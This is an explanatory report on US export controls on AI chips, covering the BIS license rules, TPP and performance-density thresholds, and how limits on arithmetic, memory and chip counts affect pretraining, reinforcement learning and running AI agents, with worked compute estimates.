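# Export controls on AI chips and who can train and run AI agents

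## The chips, the clusters and the license system

Export controls on AI chips require a company to get a government's permission, called a license, before it sends powerful AI processors to certain countries or customers. The United States has had such rules since October 2022, mainly against China, and has changed them many times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and grants the licenses.

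The controls affect AI agents because both training and running an agent take a great deal of computing power. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with little human direction, calling tools such as a web browser or a code editor and reading the results. Training the model takes a large number of chips working together for weeks or months. Running it then takes more computing power for every user, for as long as people use it. A chip shortage can limit either activity, and not necessarily both equally. A country could have enough chips to train a good agent but too few to offer it to millions of people, or enough to run other people's models but too few to train its own.

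### What an AI chip does

A neural network is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies the input by the parameters and adds up the products. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small circuits that do them simultaneously. The American company Nvidia released the H100 chip in 2022, and analysts still use it as a unit of measure. It performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

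One chip is still far too slow to train a large model. At its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 would need about 320 years for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100s could finish in 12 days at peak speed, though real runs take longer because chips never stay at their peak. Memory is the other reason for using many chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. The developer needs 13 chips just to hold the parameters, and more to leave room for the computation. Data centers therefore connect chips into clusters, with thousands or tens of thousands working on one job.

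When a job is split across chips, they have to keep exchanging partial results, and a chip does nothing useful while it waits for data from another. If the links are slow, adding chips to a cluster soon stops helping. Nvidia sells the H100 in servers of four or eight chips, joined by its own NVLink connection at 900 gigabytes per second for each chip. PCIe, the standard connector in the same server, runs at 128 gigabytes per second. A separate network connects the servers.

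Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, also limits how fast the chip can run a model. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about a fortieth of a second to read its full 80 gigabytes. A model writes text one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word), and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token. If the parameters fill the memory and there is one user, the chip can generate at most about 42 tokens per second, however fast its arithmetic is. Chip designers increase bandwidth by placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

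US rules single out a chip's arithmetic speed, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines the last two. "Interconnect bandwidth" is the two-way total over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package. "Total DRAM bandwidth" is the total between the chip and its memory, whether the memory is HBM or a cheaper type. If a manufacturer leaves traffic to memory out of the interconnect figure, it must include that traffic in the memory figure, so rerouting a connection does not remove it from the count.

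### Total processing performance

For arithmetic speed the rules have a measure of their own, total processing performance, or TPP. The formula, from the advanced computing rule that BIS (2023) issued in October 2023, is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed that manufacturers print on a specification sheet. The bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied, or of the longer one if they differ. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

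For the H100 the calculation ought to take one line, but the specification sheet contains a trap. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a company that rents out the chips, this number assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a matrix and so appears to work twice as fast. BIS counts only dense matrices, with nothing skipped. Half of 3,958 is 1,979, and

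1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers, the H100 does about 989 trillion dense operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824, practically the same score. Chips tend to do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest.

The table compares the H100 with three later Nvidia chips that come up repeatedly in the history of the controls. The figures for the H20, H200 and B200 are rounded from commonly quoted specifications. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's generation.

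| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 900 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fit under the American limits. Its TPP is only 15 percent of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is higher. A developer needs several times as many H20s as H100s to train a large model, but loses much less performance when running a finished one. A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training more than running. By January 2026 BIS was using two limits together, a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, to decide which chips could get a more lenient review for China. The H200 meets both limits, and the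 B200 meets neither.

BIS also divides TPP by the area of the chip's most advanced silicon. The result, "performance density", catches small but efficient chips that a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. Exporters can calculate all of these measures from a chip's published specifications, but the measures don't reflect how well the chip performs in practice, which varies with the software and the cluster around it.

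### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs its chips in California but owns no factory that could make them, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. PNY's datasheet *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* lists 80 billion transistors for the H100 and identifies the TSMC process used to make it. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, also uses TSMC. Samsung, in South Korea, is the other big manufacturer of advanced chips on the American side of the dispute. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

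The factories in turn depend on machines that only a few companies can build, most of them American, Dutch or Japanese. Supply is most concentrated in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines for it. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee in favor of stronger controls, Feith (2026) calls EUV the clearest case of a control that has worked. The US has coordinated with the Netherlands on this control since 2019, and China still cannot make frontier chips at scale.

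A single government can restrict the chip trade because the suppliers are few and based in the United States or friendly countries, and almost every stage of production uses American designs or machines. American control is far from complete, though. Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese firms still sell China chipmaking tools, parts and servicing, and that American firms do the same from their offshore sites. China also has its own designer of AI chips, Huawei, and the American license system cannot block its Ascend series.

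### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The legal basis is the Export Administration Regulations, which cover items that originate in the United States. That coverage alone would not reach a processor made in Taiwan and shipped directly elsewhere in Asia, so BIS uses the foreign-direct product rule for such chips.

Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad falls under the regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself such a direct product. BIS counts any equipment essential to production as a major component, including testing equipment. Chips made in Taiwan on machines derived from American technology can therefore fall under American law, even if they have never been in the United States. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies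 regardless of destination. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it rewrote other parts of the system in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The seller of an item covered by the regulations must determine whether the sale needs a license. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS gives controlled items a classification number, which is 3A090 for AI chips above the thresholds and 4A090 for computers containing them. Some sales that would otherwise need a license qualify for an exception.

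The regulations distinguish exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* covers sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) covers a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. If an American dealer ships a server to Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian buyer sends it on to Shenzhen, that is a reexport. If the buyer instead sells it to the company next door, or keeps it and puts it to a different use, that is a transfer, even if the server stays where it is.

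The more lenient review of January 2026 applied only to exports from the United States. BIS still reviewed reexports to China, including direct shipments from other countries, under the old, stricter policy. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States to qualify for the more lenient review.

Renting chips is harder to cover under the license system, because no chip crosses a border or changes hands when a company in Shenzhen logs in to a data center in Malaysia and trains a model there. BIS had no working rule for most such remote access until November 2026. The rule it then issued applies the license requirement to the shipment of chips to the data center and to a later change in whom the data center serves.

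### Destination, headquarters and end use

Much of the system depends on lists of countries. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the rules name it separately. In October 2023, BIS extended its controls on chipmaking equipment from China and Macau to 21 other embargoed countries, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Groups D:1 and D:4 add many countries that are not under an embargo, including several Gulf states.

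A control by destination depends only on where the chips are going. A control by headquarters depends on where the buyer is based. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that shipments to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a license wherever in the world the company takes delivery. A control by end use depends on what the chips will be used for. Long-standing controls of this kind cover military uses and nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and the remote-access rule is a new end-use control. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organizations to which sellers may not ship controlled goods without a license.

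Suppose a data center company in Malaysia orders a rack of B200 servers in December 2026. In November, BIS added Malaysia to the countries it considers a high risk for diversion, so the destination alone now triggers a license requirement, with an exclusion for American-headquartered buyers whose supplier files reports. A year earlier, the destination would not have triggered the requirement, but the company would still have needed a license if it belonged to a Chinese group. If it was Malaysian-owned and planned to rent most of the rack to a Chinese developer, neither its location nor its ownership would have triggered the requirement. Only a control on end use covers that case, and unlike the other controls, it depends on the seller having "knowledge" of the use, which a buyer can choose not to disclose.

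### What a presumption of denial is

BIS and other agencies review each license application under a policy that BIS has announced beforehand. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In the October 2023 rule, BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications for China and the rest of D:5, and to those for companies headquartered there. It applied a presumption of approval to other controlled destinations.

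Under a presumption of denial, an applicant can still try to persuade BIS to grant a license. *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, a lawyer's note for clients by Loveless, overstates the formal rule when it says that most applications were automatically rejected. Most companies, however, seem not to apply. When BIS moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, it estimated that it would receive 100 more applications a year, because exporters are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much trade the controls prevent.

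### The stated aims

The official reason for the controls is military. In the October 2023 rule, BIS described the chips as critical to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and "high-tech surveillance applications". It argued that AI models trained on the chips can improve the design and use of these weapons, and that China wants the chips so that its armed forces can overtake those of the United States and its allies. BIS also cited a second purpose from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, which treats American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as itself a matter of national security.

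Those two purposes call for different policies. A policy aimed at weapons would have little reason to restrict a Chinese company that sells shopping assistants, while one aimed at leadership would treat it like any other competitor. BIS says that it tries to keep the controls focused and to avoid undue interference with ordinary trade, but a TPP threshold applies whether the buyer is a weapons laboratory or a shopping site, and the presumption of denial covered commercial buyers in China as well as military ones. Morrison Foerster describes the long-term effort as one to limit Chinese companies' computing power for frontier AI with "military and civilian purposes". That description seems closer to how the rules work than the official emphasis on weapons.

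The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage, "targeted cyber-disruption, algorithmic theft, and weaponized disinformation" to weapons in its list of dangers. Its one exemption for ordinary business covers systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media, which BIS considers less of a threat. Commercial AI agents have no such exemption. BIS aims to keep out of reach enough computing power for "training or running of advanced SI models" ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term an executive order has put in place of "AI"). The controls are therefore aimed at the everyday operation of agents as well as their development.

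## How training and running an agent use computing power

A developer uses computing power on an agent in three stages: pretraining, when the model learns to predict text; reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks; and inference, when it works for users. A cluster of 750 H100 chips can serve as an example for all three, though it is tiny by the standards of the leading companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to the median estimate in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power.

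### Pretraining

In pretraining the model reads trillions of tokens and tries to predict each one from those before it. Every parameter that takes part in a prediction costs one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations per token. The computer then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, because the computer has to trace the error both to each layer's parameters and to each layer's input. The total is 6:

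training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the length of pretraining as 14.8 trillion tokens, so

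6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed (989 trillion operations per second per chip), 750 H100s would need 128 days.

Forty percent is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed between 15 and 35 percent for pretraining, and at 25 percent the example takes 205 days. DeepSeek's own run used 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, which comes to 148 days on 750 chips. The example's estimate at 40 percent is lower partly because the formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put the full requirement at about 250 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 222 billion. With their figure, the cluster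 needs 144 days at 40 percent. This is close to DeepSeek's 148, but the match makes the estimate look somewhat more accurate than it is, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle twice as fast.

### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at completing tasks. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives it a batch of tasks, such as bugs to fix, and has it attempt each one several times. A program scores the attempts, for example by running the software's tests, and the training system adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted model then starts on the next batch.

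Training an agent on its own attempts at tasks takes a lot of computing power because the developer has to keep generating new attempts. Pretraining text stays the same throughout, but an attempt records what one version of the model did, and each update produces a new version. Common methods also need several attempts per task because the model learns from the differences between them. If all the attempts at a task succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from them, and the computing power used to generate them is wasted.

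Generating an attempt usually takes more time than learning from it, even though it should take fewer operations (2 per active parameter per token, against 6). *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which generation took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent of each training step. In the paper's own smaller test, the share was 49 percent, rising to 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length. Some of this time is spent waiting, because an update cannot start until the slowest attempt in the batch has finished, and agents must also wait for tools to respond. But the main cause is that chips generate text inefficiently, which *SortedRL* (2026) attributes to the limited bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory.

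Training after pretraining and context extension took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models and agents that followed depend much more on this later training.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference involves no training, so it requires only the forward calculation, which takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, or about 74 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3. This formula applies to both reading and writing tokens, but chips do the two at very different speeds.

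When a model reads a prompt, the chip can process thousands of tokens together because they are all available at the start. It fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for all of those tokens, so its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch every parameter again for each new token, and for a single user it does only two operations with each parameter. An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With one user and one byte per parameter, more than 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused while the model writes.

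A service can solve this by generating text for many users at once, so that each fetched parameter serves all of them. In this simple picture, about 300 users would keep the chip busy. A mixture-of-experts model needs far more users, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that a large enough group of users activates nearly all 671 billion parameters, and that the service has to spread the model over more than one server.

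Each user also needs some memory that can't be shared with other users. The model uses everything earlier in the conversation to write the next token. To avoid repeating calculations, the chip stores two sets of intermediate results for each earlier token, known as keys and values. This key-value cache grows with the conversation, and the chip reads through it for every new token. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes of cache per token, and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B needs 516. Adding users reduces how much parameter data the chip reads per user, but not how much cache data, because each user has a separate cache.

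SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s with prompts of 2,000 tokens. Each eight-chip server read 52,300 tokens per second or wrote 22,300. By the formula, reading used about 24 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic speed, and writing used about 10 percent.

Memory bandwidth is not the bottleneck for every model. DeepSeek compresses its cache, so the chip does more arithmetic on each byte it reads. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) found that this raises the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic more than a hundredfold over the standard design, enough that arithmetic may again limit speed. The links between chips then matter more too. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a common 400-gigabit network would cap DeepSeek-V3 at 67 tokens per second for each user. With the much faster links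 inside Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, the theoretical cap is about 1,200.

### Why agents use more than chatbots

Asking a chatbot a question might use a thousand tokens. An agent fixing a bug searches the code, opens files, edits them, runs tests and reads the errors. Each step is a new call to the model that includes the whole history of the session. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) puts the usual number of tool calls per session at 30 to 50 or more, and *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) found a median of 42 model calls in public records of coding agents.

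Suppose a session has 42 calls, starts with 19,000 tokens of instructions and code, and adds 1,100 tokens at each step. By the end it contains about 65,000 different tokens, but the model has processed about 1.7 million tokens of input because each call includes the earlier ones again. Doubling the number of steps more than doubles the total input, since there are twice as many calls and the average call includes a longer history.

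In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' token use by running eight models four times each on every one of 500 real software problems. An average agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-step reasoning problem, mostly because of input tokens. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The most expensive of four runs on a problem typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. The extra tokens often did not improve the result. Expensive runs tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved.

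Coding agents can also start several subagents to work on parts of a problem simultaneously, according to *KIMI之殇* ("The Woes of Kimi"), an essay by 01Founder (2026) on the Chinese developer Moonshot. One sentence from a user can lead to a hundred or more calls and millions of tokens.

If the key-value cache from the last call is still in memory, the chips only have to process the new tokens. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of everyday work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, found that the median step reused 119,000 tokens from the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. The cache supplied 95.7 percent of the input. Providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, but Bai and colleagues found that these tokens were still the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

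Caching saves a great deal of arithmetic but uses more memory. *CacheWise* (2026) notes that a coding agent's cache keeps growing and stays in memory for the whole session, even while the agent waits for a tool. If the service deletes the cache to make room, the next call is slow. In one test in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, reading a context of 21,600 tokens took about 2 seconds without the cache and 0.15 seconds with it. Some agents can hardly use a cache. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured reuse of up to 99 percent in some applications but 1 percent or less in research agents that rearrange their context at every step.

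### How many agents the cluster could run

Suppose the 750 H100s serve a model like DeepSeek-V3 to coding agents with contexts of 119,000 tokens, the TraceLab median. Each session's cache takes up about 8.4 gigabytes. The cluster has 60,000 gigabytes of memory, and each copy of the model's parameters takes up 671 gigabytes. If several copies and some working space use half the memory, the other half can hold the caches of about 3,600 sessions.

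Generation speed gives a separate estimate. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, when an average of about 1,800 H800s generated 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. At the same rate, the cluster's 750 chips could generate about 38,000 answers at once. But DeepSeek's figures come mostly from short exchanges, with an average context of 4,989 tokens, and an agent's context is 24 times as long. If generation slows in proportion, the cluster can generate text for about 1,600 agents at a time. If agents also spend half their time waiting for tools, it can keep about 3,200 sessions open.

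The cluster could therefore run roughly 3,000 sessions, but this estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. In the benchmark sessions in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, contexts reached only 16,000 to 40,000 tokens, and at those lengths the cluster could run three to seven times as many sessions. With a model that has Llama's larger cache, it could run only about 500. The estimate also understates the work of reading, because agents take in more new text per token written than DeepSeek's users did. At the SGLang Team's speed, a chip would need at least 18 seconds to rebuild one lost cache. Software makes an even bigger difference. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 116 tokens per second per chip, about a ninth of DeepSeek's rate, when each user gets 30 per second. A service with that performance might run only a few hundred agents.

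With 3,000 sessions, the cluster would complete about 12 million agent steps a day. It could serve 30,000 programmers whose agents take 400 steps a day per programmer, which is heavy but not unusual use. If it ran a chatbot instead, it could serve about 14 million people who each requested ten 500-token answers a day. Both user estimates assume constant demand around the clock, but actual demand always varies.

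The cluster could also use its agent sessions for reinforcement learning. A batch might contain 500 tasks with 16 attempts at each, where every attempt is a 42-call session like the one above. Their contexts average about 41,000 tokens, so all 8,000 attempts fit in memory together and take about 15 minutes to generate. Training on them takes another six or seven minutes at 40 percent of peak throughput. Generation therefore takes up about 70 percent of the time, in line with the lower of the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected. A thousand rounds of generation and training would occupy the cluster for two weeks.

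### How developers divide their chips

Developers rarely publish how they use their computing power, but several have had to disclose what they spend on it when offering shares. Epoch AI compiled the figures below from company filings and, for Anthropic, from press reports.

| Developer | Period | Research and training (millions of dollars) | Inference (millions of dollars) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
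| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 40% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 21% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 5% |

OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025 and half to serve customers, according to Epoch AI, after giving more to research and training in 2024. Anthropic's share for customers seems to have fallen since. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went to serving customers. The low customer shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, could reflect a shortage of chips or of customers. Z.ai's revenue in those six months was only $27 million, so a shortage of customers is the simpler explanation for that period.

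Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should spend similar amounts on training and running models, because it can often get the same performance by using more computing power for either. If a developer spends much more on one, moving some of that money to the other would probably help. This assumes that the developer can shift computing power freely, which a company with too few chips to serve its customers may not be able to do.

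AI companies spend most of their research and training budgets on work other than the final training runs for the models they release. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. These estimates are highly uncertain and cover only three companies. If the same shares applied to the example, the 128 days of pretraining would be part of a program that used the cluster for between a year and a half and nearly four years. A developer that learns from others which experiments work can skip some of that additional work.

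### What each hardware limit restricts

The chips compared in the previous section would perform very differently in the two halves of the example. The table assumes 750 of each chip, running at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Days to repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | Memory bandwidth compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 856 | 1.2 times |
| H100 | 128 | 1 |
| H200 | 128 | 1.4 times |
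| B200 | 56 | 2.4 times |

A limit on arithmetic speed, such as a ceiling on TPP, mostly restricts pretraining. For a developer that can only buy H20s, a pretraining run that would otherwise take four months takes more than two years on the same number of chips. The developer could still finish in four months with almost seven times as many H20s, if it can afford them and link them. When running agents, the H20's fast memory makes up for much of its slower arithmetic. It helps less with DeepSeek's compressed cache, which makes arithmetic speed matter more.

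A limit on memory restricts running agents and most of reinforcement learning. Memory bandwidth determines how fast the chips can generate text, and memory capacity determines how many sessions they can hold at once. The H200 would not make pretraining faster than on the H100, but it can serve more users. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports a peak of 2,965 tokens per second per chip, compared with 1,376 for the H100. At 50 tokens per second for each user, the reported gap is thirteenfold, though much of that must come from differences in software. A developer that can buy H200s but not B200s, as the American limits of January 2026 would allow, gets a chip that is good for running agents but dated for pretraining.

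Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a limit on chip memory also slows the development of better agents. A regulator who wanted to treat training and running differently therefore could not cleanly do so by setting separate limits on arithmetic and memory.

A limit on the total number of chips restricts both training and running agents. A cluster of 375 H100s takes 256 days to pretrain the model and can run 1,500 sessions. The developer may be able to accept slower training, since it only has to pretrain a model once, but users who want an agent now will not wait eight months for one. The cluster also cannot serve the current model while it is pretraining the next one.

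### Which jobs can be split between distant data centers

Pretraining is the hardest job to split between sites. If the example cluster processes 60 million tokens between updates, it updates the model about every 45 seconds. Suppose half of the chips are in another country. Each half calculates its own adjustments to the 671 billion parameters, and the two must combine them before either can continue. At two bytes per parameter, each set of adjustments is 1.3 terabytes and takes 107 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. A company that owns faster private lines can solve this problem, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. Developers can also let each site make several updates before combining the results, though this may make the model worse.

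A single copy of the model cannot be split between the sites. In nearly every one of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, chips send tokens to one another's experts and back, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that each exchange takes about 121 microseconds. A signal takes about 5,000 microseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber.

Reinforcement learning splits across sites more easily because the model's attempts do not depend on each other. Distant sites can generate attempts and send back a few gigabytes of text, while the main site does the learning and sends out new parameters. Sending a full copy of the parameters takes less than a minute over the same 100-gigabit line, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole cycle. Some developers already keep generating attempts during the update. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version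 of itself, which the developer has to correct for.

Inference is the easiest work to spread across data centers because agents' sessions are independent of one another. A company can send users to whichever data center has room, as long as each session stays close to its cache. Anthropic already uses software to distribute its work over several cloud companies and four families of chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this software as a kind of router.

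Eight groups of 94 H100s in eight countries could run about as many agents as one cluster of 750, and could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning. They would be nearly useless for pretraining a model of DeepSeek-V3's size without exceptionally good network links between them. A regulator that looks only for large clusters can find where a developer could pretrain such a model, but will miss much of the capacity for running one.

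## 2022 to January 2025: the first limits and the models trained under them

The first American limits on AI chips, announced on October 7, 2022, covered chips suited to large clusters. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China only if the chip met both of two thresholds. First, its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processed, had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches that level with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. BIS later refined this measure and named it total processing performance (TPP). Second, the chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

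Training a large model across thousands of chips requires both fast arithmetic and fast data transfer between chips. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, scores above 4,800 but has only a PCIe connector, so it needed no license. A networking chip moves a great deal of data but does little arithmetic, so it would not meet both thresholds either.

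BIS also required a license for many items headed for a "supercomputer" in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100,000 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. At Nvidia's published speeds, about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia had two data center chips above both thresholds, the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. It made a version of each for China with slower links. The link speeds below are the sum of each chip's speeds over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, and PCIe, because the rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs. All the figures except the H800's NVLink speed come from commonly quoted specifications.

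| Chip | Arithmetic score (threshold 4,800) | Link speed in gigabytes per second (threshold 600) | License for China, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | No |

The H800's arithmetic performance was more than three times the threshold, but the chip was still legal to export because its links were 12 percent below the threshold for link speed. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, report that Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and reduced its speed on 64-bit calculations. AI training hardly uses 64-bit numbers, so Nvidia probably made the second cut with the supercomputer definition in mind.

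The slower links made training harder but not impossible. An H800 can send 200 gigabytes per second in one direction to the other chips in its server, or about 160 in practice. Its connection to other servers carries about 40. A developer could recover much of the lost performance by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. The H800 lost even less performance when running a model, because Nvidia did not change its memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the average output of DeepSeek's H800s at 1,850 tokens per second for each chip generating answers. SemiAnalysis measured a peak of 1,376 on the unrestricted H100 with other software.

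### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and dropped the link-speed threshold. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that threshold, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The A800 and H800 now needed a license based on their computing performance alone.

With only the 4,800 limit left, a manufacturer could have sold the same computing power in smaller pieces. BIS closed that route with a second measure:

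performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced silicon, in square millimeters

The area covers all processing silicon made with modern, non-flat transistors, including the small memories built into it, but not the separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The H100's silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. The A100's is 6.0. For data center chips, BIS set these limits:

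| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100 into eight smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below 4,800, but would still need a license because its density would still be 19.4. If Nvidia had cut it into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and fall outside every limit. Nvidia could not avoid the limits by selling the ten chips on one circuit board, though, because BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips on a board. The buyer would have to connect ten separate boards, and the slow links between them would cause delays.

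CSET suggests that officials wanted a TPP limit of 1,600 but feared that it would also catch old data center chips and gaming cards. Density separates old chips from new ones because newer chips do more arithmetic in the same area. BIS made an exception for gaming cards. Cards with a TPP below 4,800 needed neither a license nor notice to BIS. Above that, the seller had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. The RTX 4090, which the 2022 rules did not restrict, now required this notice.

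BIS extended the license requirement from China and Macau to about 40 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to make it harder to pass chips on to China. It announced a presumption of approval for buyers in those countries unless their parent company was from China or another embargoed country.

### A license that follows the company

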